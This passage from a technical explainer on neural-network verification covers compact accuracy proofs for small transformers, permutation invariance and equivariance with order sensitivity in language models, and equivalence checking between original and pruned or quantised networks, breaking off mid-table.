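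| 10 | 0–63 | 99.88% | 91.4% | 67.4% | 2^86, 2^28, 2^23 |
| 10 | 0–127 | 99.72% | 88.2% | 62.2% | 2^96, 2^31, 2^24 |
| 20 | 0–63 | 99.5% | 88.4% | 56.1% | 2^148, 2^29, 2^24 |

For five or more inputs, the accuracies are estimates from sampling, because brute force is impractical. For 20 inputs, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, while the cubic proof takes less than two minutes.

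### Short proofs and tight bounds

Sampling is a better way to measure these networks' accuracy, because it is fast and gives a figure much closer to the truth than 95.3% or 70.2%. The proofs are more useful as a test of whether someone understands the network. Gross told Filan that the project started as an attempt to get proofs and gradually became a way of grading explanations. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high bound in few operations.

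To measure how much a proof leaves unexplained, Gross and colleagues count the values it has to look up because no known pattern predicts them. Brute force on four inputs has to look up 64 scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion values. The cubic proof needs about 16,000, mostly the entries of the tables for attention, V and D. The sub-cubic proofs need between 4,000 and 8,000.

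The bound is generally lower for shorter proofs, because every simplification discards some detail. It also depends on how accurate the explanation is. Among sub-cubic proofs of the same kind, the bound tends to be higher for networks whose attention table is closer to a single repeated row. For one kind of proof, this closeness accounts for about 41% of the variation in the bound.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The part of the attention table that the repeated row leaves out looks random and has almost no effect on the answers, but a proof has to show that the effect is small. For example, a thousand errors of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but they could add up to 10, and a proof must allow for 10 unless it can rule that out.

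The problem gets worse when errors pass through several steps. The network obtains its attention table by multiplying four matrices. Approximating the finished table gives a small error. Approximating the individual matrices first takes less computation, but the worst-case error of their product is then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound becomes trivial. In this network, one can avoid the problem by multiplying the matrices out. With non-linear layers between them, Gross said in the interview, one would have to consider so many combinations that the work would be equivalent to running every input.

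### Proofs for addition and permutations

The Max-of-K networks have no ReLU neurons. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with ReLU neurons that were trained to add two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Their main network has a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Earlier researchers had described what goes into this layer and what comes out, but had checked how the layer turns one into the other only by trying every input to the network.

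Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and the total area is close to a multiple of cos(k(a + b − c)), where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is a frequency the network has learned. This cosine is largest when c is the correct sum. Since the slope of the curve is never more than 2, the widths and positions of the rectangles limit the error. One can therefore bound the error for all inputs at once, in time proportional to the number of neurons and possible answers. The bounds were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the actual errors were between 3% and 5%. This shows that the explanation is at least partly right, but the bounds apply only to the layer's output and don't establish the network's accuracy.

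In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proved accuracy bounds for networks with ReLU neurons. Their networks receive two of the 120 rearrangements of five objects and must return the result of performing one after the other. Two earlier research groups had given different explanations of how such networks work.

Wu and colleagues first build an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly. They then calculate the margin by which this network scores the right answer above the others, and a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. Wherever the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must be right too. Because the idealised network treats all pairs of inputs symmetrically, running it once gives the margin for all 14,400 pairs.

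This approach proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, in about a third of the time brute force took. The bound was 0% for roughly half. Wu and colleagues examined these failures and found that many of the networks did not fit their explanation. Some, for example, lacked neurons that it requires. One of the earlier explanations gave a bound of 0% for every network.

A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, while a low bound is weaker evidence against one, because a correct explanation may be used poorly in the proof. Wu and colleagues also ran a more common kind of test, altering parts of a network and observing the effect. It gave similar results for a network that they knew did not fit the explanation.

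*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that certain idealised networks for modular addition almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons goes to infinity. A theorem like this gives no bound on a trained network's accuracy unless there is also a limit on how much the trained network differs from the ideal one.

### Larger networks

These networks are all far smaller than a language model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) regard compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, but say that getting informative bounds for much larger models is an open problem.

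The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is more pessimistic. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes provable guarantees for large networks as "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including those that don't affect its behaviour. ARC compares this to a problem about the digits of π. Mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits to be zeros, since no pattern suggests otherwise, but they have not been able to prove it.

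ARC prefers to assume that there is no hidden structure until someone points it out, and to estimate the accuracy on that basis. Its estimate for the Max-of-K networks follows roughly the same reasoning as the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. The estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, but it might be too high, and new information about the network could overturn it.

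Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to larger proofs. One of his ideas is to train a network a little further to remove useless noise, although the proof would then apply only to the altered network. Further training doesn't remove noise from parts that do something useful elsewhere. Gross thinks those parts would have to be rearranged systematically, so that it would take little computation to prove a bound on how much they interfere with each other. He also likes the idea of proving what one can about the structured parts and sampling the rest.

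His most concrete plan uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all layers of a model as a combination of a few features from a large collection. A proof could check how errors in each feature spread through the model and how pairs of features interact, instead of following every input separately. This would take roughly as much computation as running the model n² times, where n is the number of features. That can be much less than running it on every input in a large set, but the resulting bound is useful only if the features interact weakly.

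More recent proofs about transformers cover more realistic components but do not bound accuracy. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) give an algorithm that can prove that a model's output after a certain text stays the same whatever one adds, up to a given length. They tested it on a one-layer transformer with ReLU neurons and the normalisation step that language models commonly use. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention, such as which parts of the input receive the most, for all inputs in a limited neighbourhood of a given one.

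### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

Other researchers have looked for the smallest networks that are still hard to explain. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small trained networks as monthly challenges, including a one-layer transformer that finds the maximum of a list of single-digit numbers. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The family ARC has studied most consists of recurrent networks that read a list of real numbers and return the position of the second largest. Checking every input is impossible because there are infinitely many, and accuracy is defined as the probability of a correct answer when the numbers come from a normal distribution.

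The smallest such network ARC describes has 10 weights and takes two numbers as input. Like Network A, it divides the plane into wedges and is linear on each. In four of the six wedges, its answer is always right. In the other two, it multiplies the two inputs by factors that should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,000, so it can be wrong only when the inputs are almost equal. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to match that precision.

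The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Checking every region would take too much work to count as an explanation, so ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling.

A third network, with 432 weights, ten inputs and an accuracy of 95.3%, was too complex for ARC to explain fully. Some of its 16 neurons have clear functions. One approximately stores the largest of the earlier inputs, or zero if they were all negative, and another records how much the latest input raised that maximum. Most of the others have too many connections to separate in this way, and the approximation errors build up. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as random sampling does, and says that success would be a major research breakthrough.

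## Permutation invariance and equivariance

Reordering a list of numbers does not change its maximum, so a network that computes the maximum must return the same output for (3, 2) and (2, 3). We can require this permutation invariance even when no formula gives the right output. In one of Bollig's examples, a network receives the ages of m people and predicts how many votes a candidate will get. The prediction must not depend on the order of the ages.

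A permutation π rearranges the entries of a vector x = (x₁, …, xₘ), and π(x) stands for the rearranged vector.

- A network N is permutation invariant if N(π(x)) = N(x) for every input x and every permutation π.
- It is permutation equivariant if N(π(x)) = π(N(x)) for every x and π, so that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way. This requires as many outputs as inputs.

In neural network logic, invariance for two inputs and one output is

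∀x₁, x₂. ∃y. (N(x₁, x₂) = y ∧ N(x₂, x₁) = y)

and equivariance for two inputs and two outputs is

∀x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂. (N(x₁, x₂) = (y₁, y₂) ⇒ N(x₂, x₁) = (y₂, y₁)).

The ∃ after ∀ in the first sentence is harmless because y stands for an output. For m inputs, Bollig joins m! network formulas with "and", one for each permutation.

A network that sorts its inputs into ascending order is invariant, because the order of the inputs does not affect the output. It is not equivariant, because it returns (1, 2) for both (2, 1) and (1, 2), whereas equivariance would require swapping the inputs to swap the outputs. Softmax is equivariant, because reordering the scores reorders the probabilities in the same way. A network with both properties must return the same number at every output, since every reordering of its outputs has to leave them unchanged.

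### Which tasks need which property

A network should be permutation invariant if it gives one answer for a whole collection, and equivariant if it gives one answer for each member. Bollig's example of equivariance is a network that takes each hospital medical worker's probability of infection and decides whom to test or quarantine. Listing the staff in a different order should not change anyone's result.

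*Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, 2019) gives other examples of data without a natural order, such as the atoms of a molecule and the points a self-driving car's laser scanner measures. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) adds the example of galaxies in a cluster, where a network estimates each galaxy's red-shift, a measure of its distance.

| Task | What may change places | Property |
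|---|---|---|
| Predict votes from ages | people | invariance |
| Decide whom to test | staff members | equivariance |
| Recognise an object from a laser scan | points | invariance |
| Estimate the red-shift of every galaxy | galaxies | equivariance |
| Answer a multiple-choice question with the text of an option | options | invariance |

Invariance and equivariance need a more careful definition for molecules, because the record of bonds must be reordered to match the atoms. Suppose a 3-by-3 table records which pairs of three atoms are bonded. Renumbering the atoms reorders the rows and columns in the same way, so the specification should cover only 6 of the 362,880 permutations of the table's nine entries. Sannai, Takai and Cordonnier (2019), in *Universal approximations of permutation invariant/equivariant functions by deep neural networks*, therefore define both properties for any group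 of permutations, meaning a set that contains the inverse of each member and the composition of any two members.

### Two cases instead of m!

For ten inputs, the formula has 3,628,800 cases. Two of them imply all the others:

- The swap: N(x₂, x₁, x₃, …, xₘ) = N(x₁, …, xₘ)
- The shift: N(x₂, x₃, …, xₘ, x₁) = N(x₁, …, xₘ)

Both equations must hold for every x in the input region R, and R must be closed under permutation, meaning it contains every reordering of each of its vectors. For example, the set of all vectors with entries between 0 and 10 is closed under permutation.

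The proof builds every permutation from these two moves. To exchange two neighbouring entries, shift the list until they are at the front, swap them, and keep shifting until the other entries are back in their places. This is how to exchange b and c in a list of four:

(a, b, c, d) → (b, c, d, a) → (c, b, d, a) → (b, d, a, c) → (d, a, c, b) → (a, c, b, d)

Repeatedly exchanging neighbours can put a list into any order, so some chain of swaps and shifts leads from x to π(x). Because R is closed, every vector in the chain belongs to R. One of the two equations therefore applies at each step and the output never changes, so N(π(x)) = N(x).

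For equivariance, the two cases are N(g(x)) = g(N(x)), where g is the swap or the shift. Two steps g₁ and g₂ then combine as

N(g₂(g₁(x))) = g₂(N(g₁(x))) = g₂(g₁(N(x))),

and longer chains work the same way.

The argument fails if the region R is not closed under permutation. Suppose R contains only (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1). Swapping the first two entries of either vector, or shifting its entries cyclically, gives a vector outside R. A specification that compares only vectors within R therefore makes no comparisons, and the network could satisfy it while returning different outputs for the two vectors.

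With three or more inputs, checking only the swap or only the shift does not establish permutation invariance. The function that returns x₃ is invariant under the swap but not the shift. The function max(x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃, x₃ − x₁) is invariant under the shift but not the swap, since it gives 3 at (0, 1, 3) and 2 at (1, 0, 3).

A verifier can check each case by self-composition, which combines two copies of the network into one. Both copies take the same input values, so the combined network needs only m inputs. Reordering the columns of the second copy's first weight matrix applies the permutation.

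### Tolerances and chains of swaps

Network B returns 10.853 at (10, 0) and 10.042 at (0, 10), so it isn't invariant. The difference is 0.811, and no pair of inputs between 0 and 10 gives a larger one. To see this, take x₁ ≥ x₂. If the second hidden neuron is off at (x₁, x₂), then

B(x₁, x₂) − B(x₂, x₁) = 0.0811x₁ − 0.9463x₂,

and otherwise the difference is −0.0029(x₁ − x₂). Both expressions are affine, so it is enough to check the corners of the regions where they apply. Network B therefore satisfies invariance on this square with a tolerance of 0.811 but no less. If both inputs must be at least 1, the second neuron is always on, and a tolerance of 0.0261 is enough.

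With two inputs, the swap is the only reordering to check. With more inputs, a proof for the swap and the shift within a tolerance ε does not give the same tolerance for every reordering, because each step in the chain can add another ε. Suppose a network's output on the arrangements of 1, 2 and 3 is 0.1 times the number of pairs in the wrong order:

| Input | (1, 2, 3) | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 3, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
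|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Exchanging two neighbouring elements changes the output by 0.1, but reversing the list changes it by 0.3. Errors accumulate in the same way for equivariance, because reordering the outputs does not shrink them.

Checking more cases makes the chains shorter. For ten inputs, the options compare as follows:

| Cases to check | Number of cases | Steps needed for any reordering | Overall tolerance if each case holds within 0.01 |
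|---|---|---|---|
| One swap and one shift | 2 | at most 135 | 1.35 |
| Swaps of neighbours | 9 | at most 45 | 0.45 |
| Swaps of any two inputs | 45 | at most 9 | 0.09 |
| Every reordering | 3,628,799 | 1 | 0.01 |

Checking forty-five cases is still manageable and gives a guarantee fifteen times tighter than checking two. For a classifier, two cases are enough if the specification only requires the chosen class to stay the same, because that requirement is exact and no error builds up.

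### Sum pooling

Instead of checking a network after training, one can choose an architecture that is symmetric for all possible weights. Zaheer and colleagues apply the same network φ to each input separately, add the results, and pass the sum through a second network ρ:

f(x) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₘ)).

The sum is the same in any order, so f is invariant. (On a computer, the order of additions can affect the rounding, which a later section covers.) Zaheer and colleagues also prove a converse, that every continuous invariant function of a fixed number of inputs between 0 and 1 has this form. Their φ returns the powers 1, x, x², …, xᵐ. The sums of these powers determine the inputs except for their order, so ρ can compute f from them.

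For two inputs, the sums s = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁² + x₂² determine the maximum, which is (s + √(2q − s²))/2. At (3, 2), s is 5 and q is 13, so the maximum is (5 + 1)/2 = 3.

The number of values that φ returns limits what the architecture can compute. In *Universal Approximation of Functions on Sets*, Wagstaff, Fuchs and colleagues (2021) prove that m values are enough for every continuous invariant function of m inputs and that fewer are not. With m − 1 values, the worst-case error on some piecewise linear functions is no better than that of always answering 0. The reason is easiest to see for two inputs. If φ returns a single number, then φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) is a continuous function from pairs to single numbers, so it must give the same value to two different pairs, and ρ cannot distinguish them. Only the hardest functions need m values. Computing an average, for example, takes only two, however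 many inputs there are.

Another weakness is that φ processes only one input at a time. Wagstaff and colleagues give the example of judging whether a set of ingredients goes well together. φ cannot compute from a single ingredient that garlic clashes with vanilla, so ρ has to compute this from the sum, which may be hard to learn.

Zaheer and colleagues trained networks to sum lists of at most ten digits and tested them on lists of up to 100. Networks that used sum pooling remained far more accurate than recurrent networks, which read the digits in order. On a task with 40 kinds of three-dimensional object, a network of equivariant layers classified 90% of the test objects correctly from 5,000 points each and 82% from 100 points, but the best competing method, which used a grid of small cubes instead of a set of points, reached 95.5%.

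### Equivariant layers and attention

A layer without biases computes σ(Wx), where the activation function σ acts on each entry separately. For m inputs and m outputs, Zaheer and colleagues prove that such a layer is equivariant exactly when W = λI + γ11ᵀ. Here I is the identity matrix, 11ᵀ is the matrix whose entries are all 1, and λ and γ are numbers. With three inputs, W is

```
λ+γ    γ     γ
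 γ    λ+γ    γ
 γ     γ    λ+γ
```

so the i-th output is σ(λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)). In the hospital example, the result for one person depends on that person's risk and on the total risk of the staff.

The matrix has this form because reordering its rows and columns in the same way must leave it unchanged. A permutation can move any diagonal entry to any other diagonal position, so all diagonal entries are equal. The off-diagonal entries are equal to one another for the same reason. No permutation moves a diagonal entry off the diagonal, so the two values may differ. The proof by Zaheer and colleagues assumes that σ is one-to-one, as the sigmoid is. ReLU is not one-to-one, but the result still holds for it because the function ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ) determines its weights. If the layer has biases, they must all be equal.

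Stacking equivariant layers gives an equivariant network, and summing its outputs gives an invariant one. If each input is a person with several features, λ and γ become matrices. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) describes each output of such a layer as one linear map applied to the corresponding element plus another applied to the sum of the others.

Each block has two weights in place of m², but a network can have many such blocks side by side. Sannai and colleagues construct equivariant ReLU networks that approximate any continuous equivariant function on a bounded region. Their proof reduces equivariance to invariance: each output is the same function of the corresponding input and the other inputs, whose order does not matter. They say that their networks have exponentially fewer free parameters than ordinary ones, but they multiply the weight counts of the layers. Adding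 the counts, as is usual, gives a saving of a factor of m²/2, or 50 for ten inputs.

Attention is also equivariant if the network receives no information about positions and every element can attend to every other. Each element's output is a weighted sum of contributions from all elements, and the weights depend only on the elements' contents. Because attention compares elements in pairs, it can represent the clash between garlic and vanilla directly. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of elements, whereas sum pooling runs φ only once per element.

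Using attention does not make a whole network invariant. The scores of the Max-of-K transformers, for example, also depend on which number comes last.

### Averaging over orders

Any network N becomes invariant if its outputs are averaged over all m! orders of the input. For Network B this takes two runs, and the average at both (10, 0) and (0, 10) is (10.853 + 10.042)/2 = 10.4475. The result no longer depends on order, but it is still about 0.45 above the maximum.

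With ten inputs, one answer would take 3,628,800 runs. Wagstaff and colleagues discuss three ways to reduce the cost:

- **Sorting the inputs first.** This takes a single run and gives exact invariance. It works well for single numbers. If the network sorts people by age, however, it needs a rule for people of equal age, and a tiny change in one age can make two people trade places with all their other features, so the output may jump.
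- **Averaging over a random sample of orders.** The result is only approximately invariant.
- **Averaging over ordered selections of k inputs.** This is exact. For ten inputs and k = 2, it takes 90 runs of a network with two inputs. Sum pooling is the case k = 1, and attention is closely related to k = 2.

### Checking a network that was not built to be symmetric

Network A has no symmetric architecture, yet it is exactly invariant, because it computes the maximum.

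*Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs* (Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas, 2022) presents a verifier for such properties in larger ReLU networks. The user chooses an input permutation, an output permutation, bounds on the inputs and a tolerance. The property is invariance under the input permutation if the output permutation changes nothing, and equivariance if the two permutations are the same.

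The verifier follows two runs of the network together, layer by layer. It starts with a region of input pairs, where the second vector in each pair is the first one reordered. It computes exactly how the affine part of each layer transforms this region. At the ReLUs, it identifies tie classes, which are groups of neurons whose inputs always have the same sign. If the hidden layer is symmetric, a neuron in one run often has a counterpart in the other run that always receives the same value. The verifier can treat the two together, which limits how much the region is enlarged.

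The verifier also works backwards from the output, computing for each layer a set of values certain to give a result within the tolerance. If all reachable values of some layer lie in that layer's safe set, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier tries to construct a counterexample and runs the network to confirm it. If this fails, the result is "inconclusive", so the method is sound but not complete.

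Tie classes don't help with network A. Its first hidden neuron receives x₁ − x₂ in one run and x₂ − x₁ in the other. These values have opposite signs unless both are zero, so the two copies of the neuron aren't tied, even though the network's outputs always agree across the two runs.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared their prototype with Marabou, a general verifier, on networks that should output 1 for the largest input and 0 for the others. They first set the weights by hand to make the networks equivariant. The prototype took 2.3 seconds to prove that a network with ten inputs and 280 neurons was equivariant under the cyclic shift. Marabou had not finished the same task after more than 150 seconds, and it timed out on every such network with four or more inputs.

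On trained networks the results were very different. The table combines 15 tasks on finding the largest input with 17 on predicting whether two craft will collide, where exchanging the two craft should not change the prediction:

| Result on 32 tasks | Prototype | Marabou |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 0 | 1 |
| Counterexample found | 24 | 18 |
| No answer | 8 | 13 |

The prototype was usually faster on the larger networks, but it proved nothing about any trained network. The counterexamples show that training on symmetric tasks did not produce reliably symmetric networks. One network with three inputs had 100% accuracy at a tolerance of 0.5, but Marabou found an input that violated equivariance by more than 0.5.

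For the hand-built examples, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also proved less than full equivariance. They checked only the shift, and a network that returns (x₂, x₃, x₁) would pass that test without being fully equivariant. A proof for the swap would complete the argument. The collision task has only two craft, so checking a single exchange is enough.

### Order sensitivity in language models

Language models read all input as a sequence, including lists whose order has no meaning. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) gives as examples of such lists answer options, facts in a prompt, premises of a logical argument and candidate solutions that a model must judge.

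*Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives a precise requirement for inputs made up of a fixed beginning, several interchangeable units and a fixed end. The answer must stay the same when the units are reordered, with the word order within each unit preserved. For a multiple-choice question, this is invariance if the model answers with the text of an option. If it answers with a letter, the letter must change to match the option's new position, which is a form of equivariance.

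For a single question with four options, running a model without randomness on all 24 orders settles whether its answer depends on the order. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses this test protocol. The two-case shortcut doesn't save any runs here, because the swap and the shift would have to leave the answer unchanged from each of the 24 starting orders. With 20 options there are about 2.4 · 10^18 orders, so researchers have to test a selection. Many use only the 20 rotations.

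In 2023, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the answer options could change a model's accuracy by roughly 13% to 75%, depending on the benchmark, as *Bits or permutations?* (2026) recounts. They suspected that order matters most when a model is unsure between its top choices. Recent models are less sensitive but still not invariant. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports that shuffling the options affected the scores of frontier models, and those of smaller models more. For Grok 4, shuffling had a larger effect than sampling randomness.

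The lowest rates come from easy questions. In *Maya a1* (2026), the language model gemma4-31b changed its answer under at least one rotation on 0% to 2.4% of the items in three small test sets. Its average accuracy on these sets was at least 96.6%. Another 2026 study, which *Bits or permutations?* attributes to Tamba, tested four commercial models on every order and could detect position bias only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. The low rates for gemma4-31b are therefore weak evidence of how it would behave on harder questions.

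Averages can also hide violations. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured how often a model declined to answer questions about social groups. Presenting the answer options in one fixed order instead of all three rotations changed the overall rate by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, changing only the order of the options changed whether the model answered. Each of these questions is a counterexample to invariance, but their effects nearly cancel in the average.

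The effect of order is large when models act as judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) analyses experiments in which models chose between two texts. Between 8% and 84% of choices depended on the order, with a median of 40%. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell an original research design from a version with a planted flaw, and they often picked the original in only one of the two orders. When Claude Opus 4.6 did this, its explanation of the correct choice identified the flaw in 92% of cases, so most of these correct choices weren't lucky guesses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in every reward model it tested. Reward models score answers during the training of other models, so their bias can affect what those models learn.

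### Reducing order sensitivity

Developers can shuffle the options during training, average over several orders, or change the architecture. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) summarises results for the first two. After training on shuffled options, one model still changed between 2.3% and 2.8% of its answers when only the order changed. The AnyJev method averages over all rotations and corrects for a preference for certain labels. On two tasks with 20 options, it reduced the share of changed answers from 33% to 14% and 18%, but the model had to read the prompt 20 times for each answer. Averaging over rotations guarantees invariance only under rotations, so other reorderings can still change the answer.

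An architectural change can remove the dependence on option order entirely, at least in exact arithmetic. If all options have the same position numbers and cannot attend to one another, the text after them draws on the options through a weighted sum, which is the same in any order. However, the model then can't compare the options while processing them. Shared position numbers alone are not enough in a typical language model, because later options can attend to earlier ones but not the other way round.

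*Maya a1* tests a "parallel layout" of the options in a model that chooses one in a single pass. On a set of 82 hardware items with five options each, the original model, Laya, changed 31.7% of its answers when the options were rotated. A later version, Maya-v1, changed 2.4%, and a version with the parallel layout changed none. On the other two sets, the parallel version changed one answer out of 106 and one out of 58. The sets are too small to separate the effect of the layout from that of other improvements, and the rotations cover only five of the 120 possible orders.

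A model could also put the list into a standard order internally before answering. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* proves that a decoder-only transformer (one where each position can attend only to earlier ones) made solely of attention layers cannot learn to do this in general, even if the prompt describes how the list was shuffled. Practical language models are also decoder-only, but they contain other kinds of layers, so the theorem doesn't rule it out for them. A program outside the model can always sort the list first.

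### When order should matter

A network that predicts which team in a game of bridge can bid game should be invariant under only some permutations of the four hands. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that exchanging the hands of partners, such as north and south, should not change the answer, but exchanging north's hand with east's may. Of the 24 permutations, only 4 keep every hand with the same team, and these are generated by exchanging north with south and east with west. A network invariant under all 24 could not take into account which team holds which cards.

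Order matters even more clearly in sentences. Sum pooling over words gives the same result for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Zhang contrasts sets with sentences for this reason, and the specification for language models allows whole options to be reordered but not the words inside them. But an option such as "both of the above" changes meaning when it moves, so the specification should cover only reorderings that leave the right answer unchanged.

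Equivariance can also conflict with the purpose of a network. If two staff members have the same risk of infection, swapping them leaves the input unchanged, so an equivariant network must give them the same result. A hospital with only one test left would need a network that breaks the tie, for example by selecting whoever comes first on the list, and such a network is not equivariant.

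## Equivalence of two networks

An engineer who trusts one image classifier can require a new classifier to give the same answers. The trusted network, called the reference, replaces a definition of the right answer for every possible picture, which nobody can write down. This makes equivalence comparatively easy to formalise, as Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. The claim that Network B finds the maximum within some tolerance is also an equivalence specification, with Network A as the reference.

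### Exact, approximate and same-class equivalence

Let N and M be two networks with the same number of inputs and the same number n of outputs, and let R be an input region. There are three common ways to require that they agree on R:

- **Exact equivalence:** ∀x, y, y′. (x ∈ R ∧ N(x) = y ∧ M(x) = y′ ⇒ y = y′)
- **Equivalence within ε:** ∀x, y, y′. (x ∈ R ∧ N(x) = y ∧ M(x) = y′ ⇒ |y₁ − y₁′| ≤ ε ∧ … ∧ |yₙ − yₙ′| ≤ ε)
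- **Same-class equivalence:** ∀x, y, y′. (x ∈ R ∧ N(x) = y ∧ M(x) = y′ ⇒ argmax(y) = argmax(y′))

Researchers usually call same-class equivalence "Top-1 equivalence". Its exact wording matters when classes tie for the highest score. Teuber and colleagues define it as equal argmax, but then spell out a weaker condition, which requires only that every class with the highest score in N also has the highest score in M. A network M that gives every class a score of 0 meets this condition for any N, because all its classes tie. The formula above excludes such an M unless N has the same ties.

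Exact equivalence implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose N gives two classes the scores 0.51 and 0.49, and M gives them 0.49 and 0.51. Each score differs by only 0.02 between the networks, but they choose different classes. If M instead multiplies all of N's scores by 100, the two networks always choose the same class, but when N's scores are (1, 0), M's are (100, 0), so the first scores differ by 99.

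Equivalence within ε does guarantee the same class wherever N's top class leads every other class by more than 2ε. If k is the top class and j is any other, then

yₖ′ ≥ yₖ − ε > yⱼ + ε ≥ yⱼ′.

A lead of exactly 2ε isn't enough. With ε = 0.1, the scores (0.6, 0.4) can become (0.5, 0.5), which is a tie.

Tolerances add up when a network is replaced repeatedly. If an engineer replaces a network ten times, and each version's outputs are within 0.1 of the previous version's, the last version's outputs may differ from the first's by as much as 1. Exact equivalence and same-class equivalence don't have this problem.

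### When engineers replace a network

Engineers often want a smaller or faster version of a network they already have. Pruning removes weights or whole neurons. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer digits. Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". Retraining continues training an existing network, often on new data.

Developers usually check the result by comparing test accuracy before and after the change, but this can miss many differences between the two networks. If two classifiers are each right on 90% of the test pictures but never get the same picture wrong, they disagree on 20% of the test set.

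The right kind of equivalence depends on what the network's output is for:

| Change | Suitable requirement |
|---|---|
| Reorganising the same computation to run faster | exact equivalence |
| Pruning or quantising a network that predicts a quantity | equivalence within ε |
| Pruning, quantising or distilling a classifier | same-class equivalence |
| Retraining a classifier to correct known mistakes | same-class equivalence where the old network was right |

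Equivalence can also be a question about a single network. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, by Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, considers a network whose input images first go through two steps, such as a rotation and a blur. To find out whether the order of the steps matters, one can treat each order, followed by the network, as a separate function and check whether the two functions are equivalent.

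### Why comparing weights is not enough

Networks with different weights may compute the same function. One reason is that the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary. If we list Network A's hidden neurons in another order and move their output weights along with them, the weight matrices change but the output doesn't. Three neurons have only 6 possible orders, but 512 neurons have more than 10^1166.

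Another reason is that ReLU(az) = a · ReLU(z) for every positive a. We can therefore replace Network A's first hidden neuron with ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂) and halve its output weight. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, state this for whole layers. If D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, one can multiply a layer's weights and biases by D and the next layer's weights by D⁻¹:

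W₂D⁻¹ · ReLU(D(W₁x + b₁)) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁).

Negative factors don't work, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z).

One could remove these differences by scaling every hidden neuron's weights to a standard length and sorting the neurons. If the results match, the networks are equivalent, but the results can still differ for equivalent networks. For example, the earlier alternative, ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁), is equivalent to Network A, but its first neuron's weights, (−1, 1), are not a positive multiple of any neuron's weights in Network A.

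Much of the apparent difference between networks trained from different random weights comes from the order of their neurons. In *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of networks separately and matched each hidden neuron in one with a neuron in the other that responded similarly to the same data. Averaging the weights of two trained networks normally gives a much worse network. After matching, the average of two wide, fully connected networks performed about as well as the originals. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across a whole image, usually still lost accuracy. Successful averaging shows that two networks are similar but not that they are equivalent, because networks with the same accuracy can disagree on some inputs.

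### Rounding Network B

Small changes to the weights can also have a larger effect than one might expect. Rounding every weight and bias of Network B to one decimal place gives a quantised copy, B′:

| | Network B | Rounded copy B′ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) | ReLU(0.3x₁ + 0.2x₂) |
| h₂ | ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) | ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.1x₂) |
| h₃ | ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) |
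| Output | 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07 | 0.2h₁ + 0.8h₂ + h₃ + 0.1 |

No number changes by more than 0.04. But at the input (10, 10), Network B has hidden values 5.3, 10.3 and 0 and returns 9.994. B′ has hidden values 5, 10 and 0 and returns 9.1, which is 0.894 lower.

To show that this is the largest difference for inputs between 0 and 10, we can again divide the square into pieces on which both networks are affine. The second neuron switches off at slightly different places in the two networks, which adds a thin wedge where it is on in B and off in B′:

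| Part of the square | B minus B′ | Range |
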